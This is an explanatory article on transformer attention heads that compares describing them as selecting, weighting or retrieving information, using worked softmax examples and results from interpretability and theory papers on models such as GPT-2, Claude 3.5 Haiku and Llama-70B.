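# Selection, weighting and retrieval: ways of describing what attention heads do in transformers

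## What an attention head computes and what each description claims

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models and many image models. For each position in a sequence, the head compares that position with others, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the original position. Researchers agree on this arithmetic but describe it in very different ways. They write that a head selects some inputs and excludes others, that it weights them, that it retrieves an item from a memory, and sometimes that it looks for something or decides what is relevant.

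Someone who thinks that a head selects among its inputs will feel free to ignore most of them when explaining its output, unlike someone who thinks that it blends them. For a given head, one of these views is usually wrong, and an experiment can often show which.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and small squares of an image in a vision transformer. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and also needs information about the token's position in the sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for translation, with vectors of 512 numbers.

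The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from them and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the original plus everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while feed-forward (MLP) layers work on each position separately. If one word changes what the model predicts at a later word, the influence has therefore passed through at least one attention layer. After the last layer, a language model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token that might come next.

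An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, eight in the original transformer. Textbook diagrams show the heads' results concatenated and multiplied by one matrix, which makes the layer look like a single unit. Elhage and colleagues show that the same computation is a sum of separate contributions, one from each head, added to the residual stream. This makes it easier to say what "this head's output" refers to.

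### The formula, and one case by hand

Each head has its own learned matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn the residual-stream vector at a position into a query, a key and a value. The head's core computation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q holds the queries of all positions as its rows, K the keys, and V the values. The superscript T swaps K's rows and columns, so QKᵀ is a square table containing the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and a large one means a close match. d is the length of a query or key, 64 in the original design. Softmax works on one row at a time, raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. The results are the attention weights, which are never negative and sum to one. Multiplying by V adds up the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps the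 sum back to the full length of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream.

Dividing by √d keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with d. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with d = 64 a typical score before division is about 8 in magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push softmax into a region where the gradients, which training uses to adjust the model's parameters, become extremely small.

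Now take one query and three tokens, A, B and C, whose scores after the division are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which total 11.107, and dividing gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Let A have the value (1, 0), B the value (0, 1) and C the value (−1, 0). The output is

0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (−1, 0) = (0.575, 0.245)

None of the three tokens has this value. A contributes the most, but C noticeably lowers the first number even though it has less than a tenth of the weight.

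Multiplying the scores by five gives 10, 5 and 0. The weights become 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.00005, and the output is (0.993, 0.007), which is almost exactly A's value. If the scores are all zero, the weights are equal and the output is the plain mean, (0, 0.333). The same formula can therefore produce an average, something very close to a choice of one value, or anything in between, depending on the size of the scores. With d = 64, the scores without the division by √d would have been 16, 8 and 0, and A's weight would have been 0.9997. Training can undo the division, since larger entries in W_Q and W_K produce larger scores. Because the scores depend on the input, a single head can average the values on one sentence and select almost entirely one value on the next.

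### Where weight goes and what gets written

A head uses W_Q and W_K only to compute the scores, and W_V and W_O only to compute what it adds to the residual stream, so Elhage and colleagues split it into two parts. The QK circuit, built from W_Q and W_K, determines how much weight each token receives. The OV circuit, built from W_O and W_V, determines what the head adds when a token receives weight. If x_j is the residual-stream vector at position j and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to it, the head adds the sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j at position i.

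"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to show that the split between the QK and OV circuits is principled. The experiment runs the model once to record every attention weight, then again with those weights held fixed. In the simplified, attention-only transformers that the paper studies, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so everything nonlinear about attention is in the QK circuit.

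The split also causes a recognisable error. The OV circuit computes its contribution from "keep" alone, and the word "in" or "at" affects only how strongly the head adds that contribution. So if a single head in a one-layer model makes "mind" likelier after "keep … in" and "bay" likelier after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" likelier. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models, and think the correct predictions probably outweigh them for the model overall.

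In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, and changed one circuit without changing the other. They broke the residual stream into features, directions that stand for recognisable properties, so that each score becomes a sum of products between query-side and key-side features. One prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and breaks off in the next sentence after a second "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads responsible matched partly on a "name of aunt or uncle" feature at the token "Sally". When the team removed that feature from the keys only, leaving the OV circuit alone, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names.

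The result is good evidence that the QK match caused the repetition, with two reservations. Kamath and colleagues had to edit between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads at once, probably because other heads compensated for the edited ones. The method also explains only the attention scores. Each position's weight depends on the scores of all the other positions as well, and the team could examine that effect only by hand.

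The architecture puts one limit on where weight can go, whatever the head has learned. A language model that predicts the next token must not draw on later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues ensured this in the half of their model that generates text by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before softmax, which gives those tokens a weight of exactly zero. This is called causal attention. At the first token of a text, only one score is left, so its weight is 1 in every head.

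Vision transformers have no such mask. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* describes the model, and a later application to coins explains how the image is divided.

*Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) explains that an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, cut into squares of P by P pixels, yields WH/P² tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 16-pixel squares therefore yields 196 tokens. Attention is two-way, so every patch can attend to every other. The design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) adds a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image, and classifies the image from that token's final vector.

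### Where the words came from

The vocabulary is older than the transformer. Neural translation systems of the early 2010s encoded each source sentence as one fixed-length vector and translated from it, and they did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept one vector per source word, called an annotation. For each word of the translation, a small network scored all the annotations, softmax turned the scores into weights, and the model used the weighted sum. They called this a soft alignment, in contrast to a hard one that ties each translated word to particular source words. On English-to-French translation, their method raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

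"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" already contains all the competing descriptions. The model "chooses a subset" of the vectors (selection). It computes a "weighted sum", or "expected annotation" (weighting). Information in the annotations can be "selectively retrieved" by the decoder (retrieval). The decoder also "decides" which parts of the sentence to pay attention to, an early example of describing the mechanism as if it were an agent.

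Bahdanau and colleagues argue for soft alignment using the phrase "the man", which their model translated as "l'homme". A hard alignment would tie "l'" to "the" alone, but the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the next word. A soft alignment can put weight on both words. The example is not decisive, because their encoder reads the sentence in both directions. The annotation of "the" therefore already contains information about "man", and aligning to that annotation alone might have been enough. Nobody tested this by removing the weight on "man". The same problem arises in work on transformers. After the first layer, the vector at a position contains information from other positions, so a head that puts all its weight on one token may still be using several words.

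Vaswani and colleagues described attention in terms of queries, keys and values. These words are familiar from databases, where a query matches a key and returns the value stored with it. But they defined the output as a weighted sum of the values. They noted that this averaging reduces resolution, and gave each layer several heads to counteract the loss.

Later papers also mix these idioms. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a head as retrieving information, weighing the importance of tokens and drawing selectively on them. The head's query expresses what it is "looking for", and keys "advertise" what is available. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts dozens of published head types into four stages modelled on human thought. Many of the names it lists, such as "retrieval head"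 and "memory head", describe what a head does before anyone has tested that description.

### Three claims that can fail

To be worth testing, each description has to rule something out.

Selection is the claim that a head picks one or a few tokens and excludes the rest. It predicts that dropping the low-weight tokens changes little. Weighting is the claim that the head forms a graded mixture whose proportions matter, and it predicts that changing the proportions changes the result. The change has to leave the top token on top, since moving the weight to a different winner would alter the output of a selecting head as well. The three-token example gives these outputs:

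| Intervention | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores 10, 5, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0.575, 0.245) | (0.993, 0.007) |
| Drop C and rescale the other weights to sum to one | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.993, 0.007) |
| Exchange the weights of B and C | (0.421, 0.090) | (0.987, 0.000) |

Only the weighting description is true with the small scores, and only the selection description is true with the large ones. In a real model, what counts as "little" is best judged by the effect on the model's prediction, because later layers may amplify a small difference or discard a large one. The weights alone aren't enough to judge this, because a token with a weight of 0.01 and a very long value vector can contribute more to the head's output than one with a weight of 0.5.

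Retrieval is the claim that a head uses a cue to find a stored item and returns its content. If so, the head should find the matching item at any position. The attention formula itself doesn't depend on position, since reordering the key–value pairs leaves the weighted sum unchanged. But keys and queries can also carry information about position. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer models that depend mainly on this information, including one that puts its weight on the current token or the one before. Such a head may select very sharply, but it fails as retrieval because, if the relevant item is moved three places back, the head attends to whatever is now in the nearby position.

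The second half of the prediction concerns the OV circuit. In one of those models, 10 of the 12 heads copy, judging by a summary measure based on eigenvalues. When a head copies, giving weight to a token makes that token more likely to be predicted next. Elhage and colleagues consider the measure strong evidence, but not proof. "Content" must also mean only part of the content. In the original design, a value has 64 numbers and the residual stream has 512, so a head can't pass on most of what the residual stream vector could hold.

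The cue can have more than one part. Given "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", Haiku supplies "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that two matches add to the same score, one for a token that follows "Mary" and one for the name of an aunt or uncle.

One head may satisfy more than one of these claims. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, researchers have identified "name mover" heads that help complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". These heads copy the name that receives their weight. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports an average weight of 0.58 on the correct name over 500 such sentences. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the weight moved to "John", as the retrieval description predicts, at least for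 this kind of sentence.

Whether these heads perform selection remains open, because 0.42 of the weight is on other tokens and the average doesn't show whether that weight has any effect. An average of 0.58 could even come from heads that put nearly all their weight on the right name in some sentences and hardly any in others.

### Ablation and activation patching

Settling such questions requires intervening on the model. In ablation, researchers remove or replace a component's output and see what the model then does worse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a dataset. They consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

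Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another to test what that activation causes. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The usual measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", scaled so that 0 means the patch has no effect and 1 means it fully restores the first run's value.

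The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the sentence would show where the model represents the language, and could miss altogether where it recalls the fact.

Copying a component's activation from the intact run into the altered one tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Disrupting one head changes nothing if another can do the same job alone, and restoring one head changes nothing if the job also needs another that is still disrupted.

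Replacing a head's whole output is often too coarse a test of the three claims. To test selection or weighting, a researcher needs to change the attention weights and keep the values fixed. To test the part of the retrieval claim that concerns content, the researcher can keep the weights fixed and replace the value at the token the head found. If the claim is correct, the output should then carry the new content.

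Small effects need careful interpretation in all of these experiments. When researchers ablate a name mover head in GPT-2 small, backup heads that had contributed little take over some of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensation recovers about 70% of the lost effect, so the experiment shows only about 30% of it. How researchers alter the prompt also affects which heads appear important. Zhang and Nanda found that swapping in a similar word identified a different set of heads than adding random noise to the word's vector. When they measured the logit difference, patching one head at a time detected only one of the three name movers under either method.

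## Selection: how one token comes to dominate

Softmax gives every unmasked token some weight, so a head can select one token only approximately. That token's score must be far enough above the others that their combined weight is negligible. The required gap grows with the number of other tokens.

### The gap a winner needs

Suppose that one token's attention score is higher by Δ than the scores of the n − 1 other tokens, which all equal s. Softmax gives the top token a weight of

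e^(s+Δ) / (e^(s+Δ) + (n − 1)e^s) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(s+Δ) removes s, so the winner's weight depends only on the gap Δ and the number of rivals. With a gap of 5, each rival has e^(−5), or 0.0067, times the winner's weight. Nine such rivals together have 6 per cent of the winner's weight, while 99,999 together have 674 times the winner's weight.

| Tokens | Top token's weight at a gap of 5 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
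| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.94 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 13.7 |

Solving the formula for the gap gives Δ = ln(n − 1) + ln(w/(1 − w)) for a target weight w, so every tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the gap. The original transformer divides each dot product by 8, so a gap of 13.7 means that the dominant token's dot product with the query exceeds the others by about 110.

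### Why long inputs flatten the weights

The same problem arises when competing tokens have unequal scores, as they do in practice. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) assume that all scores lie between a minimum m and a maximum M, whatever the length of the input. For an input of n tokens, the largest possible numerator in softmax is e^M and the smallest possible denominator is n·e^m. No token's weight can exceed e^(M−m)/n, so every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the input grows, an effect they call dispersion.

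The scores are bounded because every layer keeps its vectors within a bounded region. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors come from a finite set. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so they map one bounded region (strictly, a compact one) to another. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of values, which can't lie outside the region that the values span. At every layer, then, the queries and keys stay within a region whose size doesn't depend on n, so their dot products are bounded too. Every head that attends to the whole input must therefore disperse as n grows.

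The theorem may not limit a head in practice until the input is very long, depending on the head's spread, the distance between its highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of source code to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the spread of each head. The average was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. The top-scoring token gets the most weight when all the others have the lowest score, but even then, a spread of 5.69 over 4,000 tokens gives it a weight of only 0.07. So a head with an average spread can't select a single token from a file of that length, even if it selects sharply in a short sentence. But the widest spread in the larger model was 32.74. In the best case, a head with that spread can keep 0.9 of the weight on one token among some 18 trillion others, so the theorem places no practical limit on it.

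In a separate experiment, the team trained a small network with one attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent at 16 items, 89.7 at 128, 53.8 at 1,024 and 12.4 at 16,384, and the weights became flatter as the sets grew. Accuracy also fell because the largest item in a large set sometimes didn't have the highest score, and sharper weights would then favour the wrong item more strongly. The team therefore advises against switching a trained model to a hard choice of the top score. Their correction lowers softmax's temperature, a number that divides the scores, when the weights are too spread out. It raised accuracy only to 57.7 per cent at 1,024 items and 14.0 at 16,384.

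### Sharpening softmax

If the necessary gap grows with log n, the obvious remedy is to multiply the scores by log n. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, does this, with a further factor s that each head learns. With equal rivals, the top token's weight becomes

1 / (1 + (n − 1)n^(−sΔ))

As n grows, this weight tends to 1 if Δ is greater than 1/s and to 0 if it is smaller, so the threshold for the gap is the same at any length. With s = 0.43, a value Nakanishi uses for illustration, a gap of 5 gives a weight of 0.94 among 10 tokens, the same as before, and more than 0.9999 among 100,000. A gap of 2 gives 0.45 among 10 tokens and 0.17 among 100,000.

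Nakanishi arrived at the logarithm by experiment. He gave a model with 162 million parameters a trainable multiplier for every context length, and after training the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. He also trained models with the new function on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and they could find a hidden fact with reasonable accuracy in text about ten times as long. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports a separate test on passkey retrieval, in which a model must find a short code in a long text. The change improved results with almost every position encoding, although a poor encoding still limited them.

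Log n is the right multiplier when all tokens except the highest-scoring one have equal scores, and the gap between those scores and the highest stays the same as the input grows. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that in general the right multiplier depends on how many scores are close to the highest. Let N(t) be the number of tokens, including the highest-scoring one, whose scores are within t of the highest. The critical multiplier Λ is the largest value of log N(t)/t over all t > 0. As the input gets longer, the top two weights converge if the multiplier grows more slowly than Λ, and all the weight ends up on one token if it grows faster.

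If all n − 1 rivals score Δ below the winner, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = Δ, so Λ is log n/Δ, as in the earlier formula. For 100,000 tokens and a gap of 5, Λ is 2.3. If two more rivals score only 0.1 below the winner, they alone give log 3/0.1, or about 11, so two near-ties require a much sharper softmax than a hundred thousand distant tokens do.

Hayase and Karakida compared this with the multipliers that work best in real models, using multipliers proportional to a power of log n. For Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat, on texts longer than its 8,192-token training window, the best power was about 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2 at 32,768. For a GPT model with 124 million parameters that learned its own multipliers, the best-fitting power was about 0.4 to 0.5. The simple logarithm, a power of 1, was best for neither model. The powers they estimated from the attention scores alone were roughly 1.7 to 2.3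 for Qwen and 0.5 to 0.7 for the GPT model, on the same side of 1 as the best powers in all eight comparisons. This is decent evidence for crowding, but it comes from two models, and the theory doesn't explain why the scores crowd together.

A different remedy replaces softmax with a function that can output exact zeros. Veličković and colleagues list sparse and hard attention among the options their theorem doesn't cover. One such function, sparsemax, returns the set of non-negative weights summing to one that is closest to the scores. If all the other tokens have equal scores, a lead of 1 is enough to give the top token all the weight, however many others there are. The drawback is mostly practical, because replacements for softmax need specialised code and don't work with FlashAttention, the standard software for fast attention. *TabICLv2* (2026), which points this out, presents a model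 for tabular data that rescales the scores instead.

Masks can also reduce the number of tokens competing for attention. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) finds that the stability of attention's output depends on the range of the scores that remain after masking. An input-dependent mask can narrow that range a lot, while one fixed in advance may do no better than full attention.

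Sharper attention isn't always better. *SSA* (2025) argues that softmax can also make attention too sharp, with one unusually large score taking nearly all the weight whether or not its token is relevant to the task. A head can therefore select a single token that is the wrong one for the task.

### What training favours

Training has to produce the gaps. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) proved that training pushes attention towards a single token in a simple model. The model has one trainable query, p, which it compares with the key k_t of each token t. It then takes the dot product of the attention-weighted mixture of tokens with a fixed vector v, and the sign of the result is the predicted label, +1 or −1. For a token x in an input with label Y, the product Y(v·x) measures how strongly that token alone would push the prediction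 towards the correct label. The optimal token is the one with the largest product, regardless of its attention weight.

A support-vector machine is a classical method for separating two groups of points with as wide a margin as possible. Tarzanagh and colleagues set up a version of it that separates each input's optimal token from the rest:

minimise ‖p‖ subject to p·(k_opt − k_t) ≥ 1 for every other token t in every input

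The solution is the shortest query that puts each optimal token's score at least 1 above its rivals.

In one of their examples, the optimal token has key (−0.1, 1) and its two rivals have keys (0, 0) and (1, 0). The shortest query that satisfies the constraints is (−0.099, 0.990), which gives gaps of 1 and 1.10. The optimal token's weight is then 1/(1 + e^(−1) + e^(−1.10)), or 0.59. A query five times as long in the same direction makes the gaps five times as wide and raises the weight to 0.99.

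This is also why the query must grow without bound. Moving weight from a worse token to the optimal one always reduces the training loss, but softmax never reaches a weight of exactly 1, so a longer query always reduces the loss a little more, and only the query's direction can converge. When the query is long, nearly all the weight not on the optimal token is on the token with the smallest gap, because e^(−gap) falls so fast. The best query of a given length is therefore the one that makes the smallest gap as large as possible, which is the support-vector solution.

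Tarzanagh and colleagues prove this for the best query of limited length, as the limit goes to infinity, provided each input has a single optimal token. Their result for gradient descent, which is used to train models, is weaker. They show that the query's length goes to infinity if all the non-optimal tokens in an input are equally bad, and that its direction converges to the solution from any starting point only if there is also just one training example. In general, gradient descent can settle on a token that is merely better than its nearest competitors, so a head can become very selective and still favour the second-best token.

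Several of the assumptions don't hold in real training. A transformer learns its values, its later layers and the token vectors themselves at the same time as its queries and keys. (The paper does treat v and p together, under further conditions on the geometry.) Training also stops after a finite time. Veličković and colleagues measured spreads in Gemma of mostly around 5 or 6, which are too small for heads whose parameters have grown without limit. They suggest this is because noisy labels keep parameters from growing arbitrarily large and the gradient almost vanishes once the attention weights are sharp.

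The choice between selection and weighting depends most on the assumption that v is linear. If it is, the value of a mixture is a weighted average of its tokens' values, so no mixture can beat the best single token. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, extend the analysis to separate key and query matrices and to nonlinear layers after the attention. In this setting, the lowest loss can require several tokens in particular proportions. They propose that the attention parameters then split into a part that grows without bound and separates a set of useful tokens from the rest, and a part that stays finite and sets the proportions within that set. They support this more with experiments than with proof. If this is right, a head can exclude most tokens, as the selection description claims, and mix the remaining few, as the weighting description claims.

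### Why a particular token wins

In a trained language model, one can ask which properties of two tokens gave the pair a high score. Kamath and colleagues answered this for the "Aunt Sally" prompt with products of features, a method that they call QK attributions. They get the features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few active features plus an error. Let feature i have strength a_i and direction u_i at the query position, and let feature j have strength b_j and direction v_j at the key position. Leaving out the error and bias terms, the score is

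Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. With 30 active features on each side, the sum has 900 terms, and sorting them by size shows which pairs of properties matter most. Because the formula is exact before softmax, nothing is lost except what the autoencoders failed to capture. Rotary position encodings, which many current models use, complicate it by making the matrix depend on the distance between the two tokens.

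In one example, Kamath and colleagues ask Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answers "No". They found two groups of heads that attend from the colour word to "banana". In the first group, which they call concordance heads, the product of the "yellow" feature in the query and the "banana" features in the key raises the attention score, and the product with "red" lowers it. The signs are reversed in the second group, the discordance heads. When they attend to "banana", concordance heads write a feature for plausible properties and discordance heads write one for statements that don't fit. The team found no clear evidence that the model first works out a banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question.

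The team tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one only in these heads' queries. The concordance heads' attention to "banana" fell, the discordance heads' attention rose, and Haiku's answer changed to "No". "Banana" receives the weight whichever answer Haiku gives, and the answer depends on which heads attend to it, so looking only at the token one head attends to most would not reveal the difference. The same heads also appear to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

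To explain why "banana" got more weight than the other tokens, we again look at the gap, which is the sum of the terms for "banana" minus the sum for each other high-scoring token. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so a large term that all the keys share has no effect on which token dominates.

### Filter heads

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied heads that pick out the list items meeting a condition. Most of their results are for Llama-70B, an 80-layer language model from Meta. A typical prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, asks for the fruit, and ends with "Answer:". At the final colon, certain heads in the middle layers concentrate their weight on the peach.

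To find out what causes this, the team stored a head's query from a prompt that asks for a fruit. They inserted it at the end of a second prompt, which had an entirely different list and asked for something else, such as a vehicle, and left that prompt's keys unchanged. The head's weight moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list.

Changing one head often didn't change the model's answer, because other heads counteracted the edit. The team therefore trained a mask over all the heads to find a small set that works together, and it selected 79, less than 2 per cent of the total. When the team replaced the queries in these heads, the model ranked the new list's fruit above the list's other items in 86.3 per cent of 512 test prompts, compared with none for 79 random heads.

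The heads had come from prompts about types of object, but they also worked for other conditions:

| Condition | Share of prompts in which the moved condition determined the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| A person's profession | 83.6% |
| The country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| A person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhyming with a given word | 4.1% |

So the condition could be moved to another list, including one in a different format or language, as long as it concerned meaning. When the prompt began with an instruction to recall the people's nationalities, the figure for nationality rose to 62.5 per cent, which suggests that a query can match a property only if the items' vectors already contain it.

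Sharma and colleagues found that the transfer still worked in 80 per cent of cases when the source prompts' lists contained no correct answer. This suggests that the stored query does not simply represent the first prompt's answer, say a plum, and match other fruit because they resemble plums. In another test, they inserted the query and also swapped the keys of the matching item and an unrelated one. The model then chose the unrelated item 78.3 per cent of the time, so the keys carry the property that the query matches. Adding the queries for two conditions, such as "fruit" and "vehicle", made the model choose an item that met either one in 65 per cent of cases.

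However, the queries encode position as well as the condition. When the transfer failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the position that the correct answer had occupied in the first list. To remove this effect, the team averaged the queries over several orders of the list, which improved the results by 7 to 10 percentage points. The scores in the table come from these averaged queries.

The model also needs these heads, at least for some tasks. The team made the 79 heads attend, at the last token, only to the marker at the start of the text, which often receives weight without contributing much. Accuracy on choosing an item fell from 100 to 22.5 per cent, but only to 99.6 per cent when they did the same to random heads. Similar ablations, with heads identified separately for each task, left accuracy at 89.8 per cent for counting the matching items and 98.6 per cent for stating whether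 any item matched, so the model mostly does those tasks in some other way.

These experiments give much stronger evidence about what determines which item gets the most weight than they do that the other items don't matter, because none of them removed only the low-weight items. They also used only short lists. Performance stayed near 80 per cent with seven wrong items, but a list of thousands would require a much larger gap between the top item and the rest.

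Putting the question before the list changes the mechanism. Moving the query between two such prompts has almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues found that the model marks each item as matching or not while it processes the list, and uses the mark later. When they replaced the items' vectors with vectors for the same words from neutral text, which removes the marks, accuracy dropped to 46 per cent. With the question after the list, the same replacement left accuracy at 96 per cent. A head that attends to the right item at the end of a question-first prompt may be responding to a selection already made in earlier layers, and its attention pattern alone wouldn't show whether the selection happened in that head or earlier.

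## Weighting: how a head mixes information

A head that spreads its weight across several tokens can produce a result that no single token holds, such as a proportion or a count. Statisticians have studied averages of this kind since the 1960s, and their formula matches what a head does with its queries, keys and values.

### Attention as a kernel average

One can estimate a house's price by averaging the known prices of other houses, giving more weight to those that resemble it most. Nadaraya–Watson regression (1964) does this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. Each house's weight is its kernel value divided by the sum of all the kernel values. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Transformer Dissection* that an attention head performs the same calculation. The query corresponds to the house being priced, the keys to the other houses and the values to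 their prices, and the kernel is exp(q·k/√d).

The usual kernel in statistics is a Gaussian, a bell curve that falls off with distance. The attention kernel contains one. Since ‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2q·k, we can solve for the dot product and get

exp(q·k/√d) = exp(‖q‖²/2√d) × exp(‖k‖²/2√d) × exp(−‖q − k‖²/2√d)

The query's length is the same in every comparison, so its factor cancels when softmax divides by the total. If all the keys are equally long, their factor also cancels, leaving only the Gaussian. *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (2026) derives the result for this case.

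When keys differ in length, a long key can get more weight than one closer to the query. For the query (1, 0) and the keys (1, 0) and (3, 0), the scores without the division by √d are 1 and 3, so the distant key gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of the key that matches the query exactly. A pure Gaussian would give it only 0.14 times the weight of the matching key. Some models therefore normalise queries and keys to a fixed length, and *Test-time regression* (2025) shows that softmax attention is then a standard regression method that fits a constant around each query. Normalising also limits how much the weights can differ. With vectors of length 1 and d = 64, the scores after division lie between −1/8 and 1/8, so no token can get more than 1.28 times the weight of another, and the head needs an extra multiplier before it can select anything.

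The multiplier sets the width of the bell curve. When the curve is wide the head averages over keys, and as it narrows the head comes closer to choosing only the nearest key. Sparsemax, which gives some keys a weight of exactly zero, is also a kernel average. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) derives it from the Epanechnikov kernel, a curve that reaches zero at a finite distance, with a width that adapts to each query. Since heads that select are kernel averages too, being able to write a head as a kernel average is not, on its own, evidence that the proportions in which it mixes information matter.

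*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that the classical method measures resemblance by plain distance between data points, while attention learns its measure of resemblance from the quantity it has to predict. Because W_Q and W_K are separate matrices, a noun can give a large weight to an adjective that gives the noun little weight, and a token need not match itself. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn any kernel of this asymmetric kind, including ones that classical kernel theory excludes.

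Tsai and colleagues tested how much these departures from the textbook help by training transformers on German-to-English translation and on predicting Wikipedia text. They changed only the kernel that compares content and kept the treatment of position the same.

| Kernel | Translation (BLEU, higher is better) | Text prediction (perplexity, lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 33.98 | 24.10 |
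| Standard, with W_Q = W_K | 33.78 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 24.13 |
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 25.91 |

A plain dot product without the exponential failed to train, probably because it can be negative. The Gaussian kernel, which leaves out the separate effect of key length, and the symmetric version both did as well as the standard kernel. Neither the effect of key length nor asymmetry was therefore necessary for good performance on these two tasks, though heads in an ordinary model may still use both.

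### When the proportion is the result

Suppose a head gives equal weight to eight tokens, three with a value of 1 and five with a value of 0. The output is 3/8, or 0.375. Dropping a token with value 0 and rescaling the weights gives 3/7, or about 0.429, while dropping one with value 1 gives 2/7, or about 0.286. Leaving out any token changes the output, so this head is correctly described as weighting tokens rather than selecting them.

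The output is a proportion, however, and six marked tokens out of sixteen would give the same 0.375. If every token has the same value along some direction, the weighted average also has that value, however many tokens there are and whatever their weights, because the weights sum to one. The head can count only if one token differs from the others, such as a marker at the start of the text. If the head gives the marker and each of c matching tokens the same high score, and every other token a very low one, the marker's weight is 1/(c + 1), which is 0.25 for three matches and 0.20 for four. A feed-forward layer can convert this weight into the count, but large counts are hard to distinguish because their weights are so close. For example, 50 and 51 matches give 0.0196 and 0.0192.

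*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a similar construction, in which the querying token spreads its weight equally over all c copies of itself. Each copy gets about 1/c, so the querying token's position vector appears in the mixture with that weight, and c can be recovered from it. In theoretical work, the exact version of this pattern is called average-hard attention. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) defines it as attention in which all the positions with the highest score share the weight equally and the others get none.

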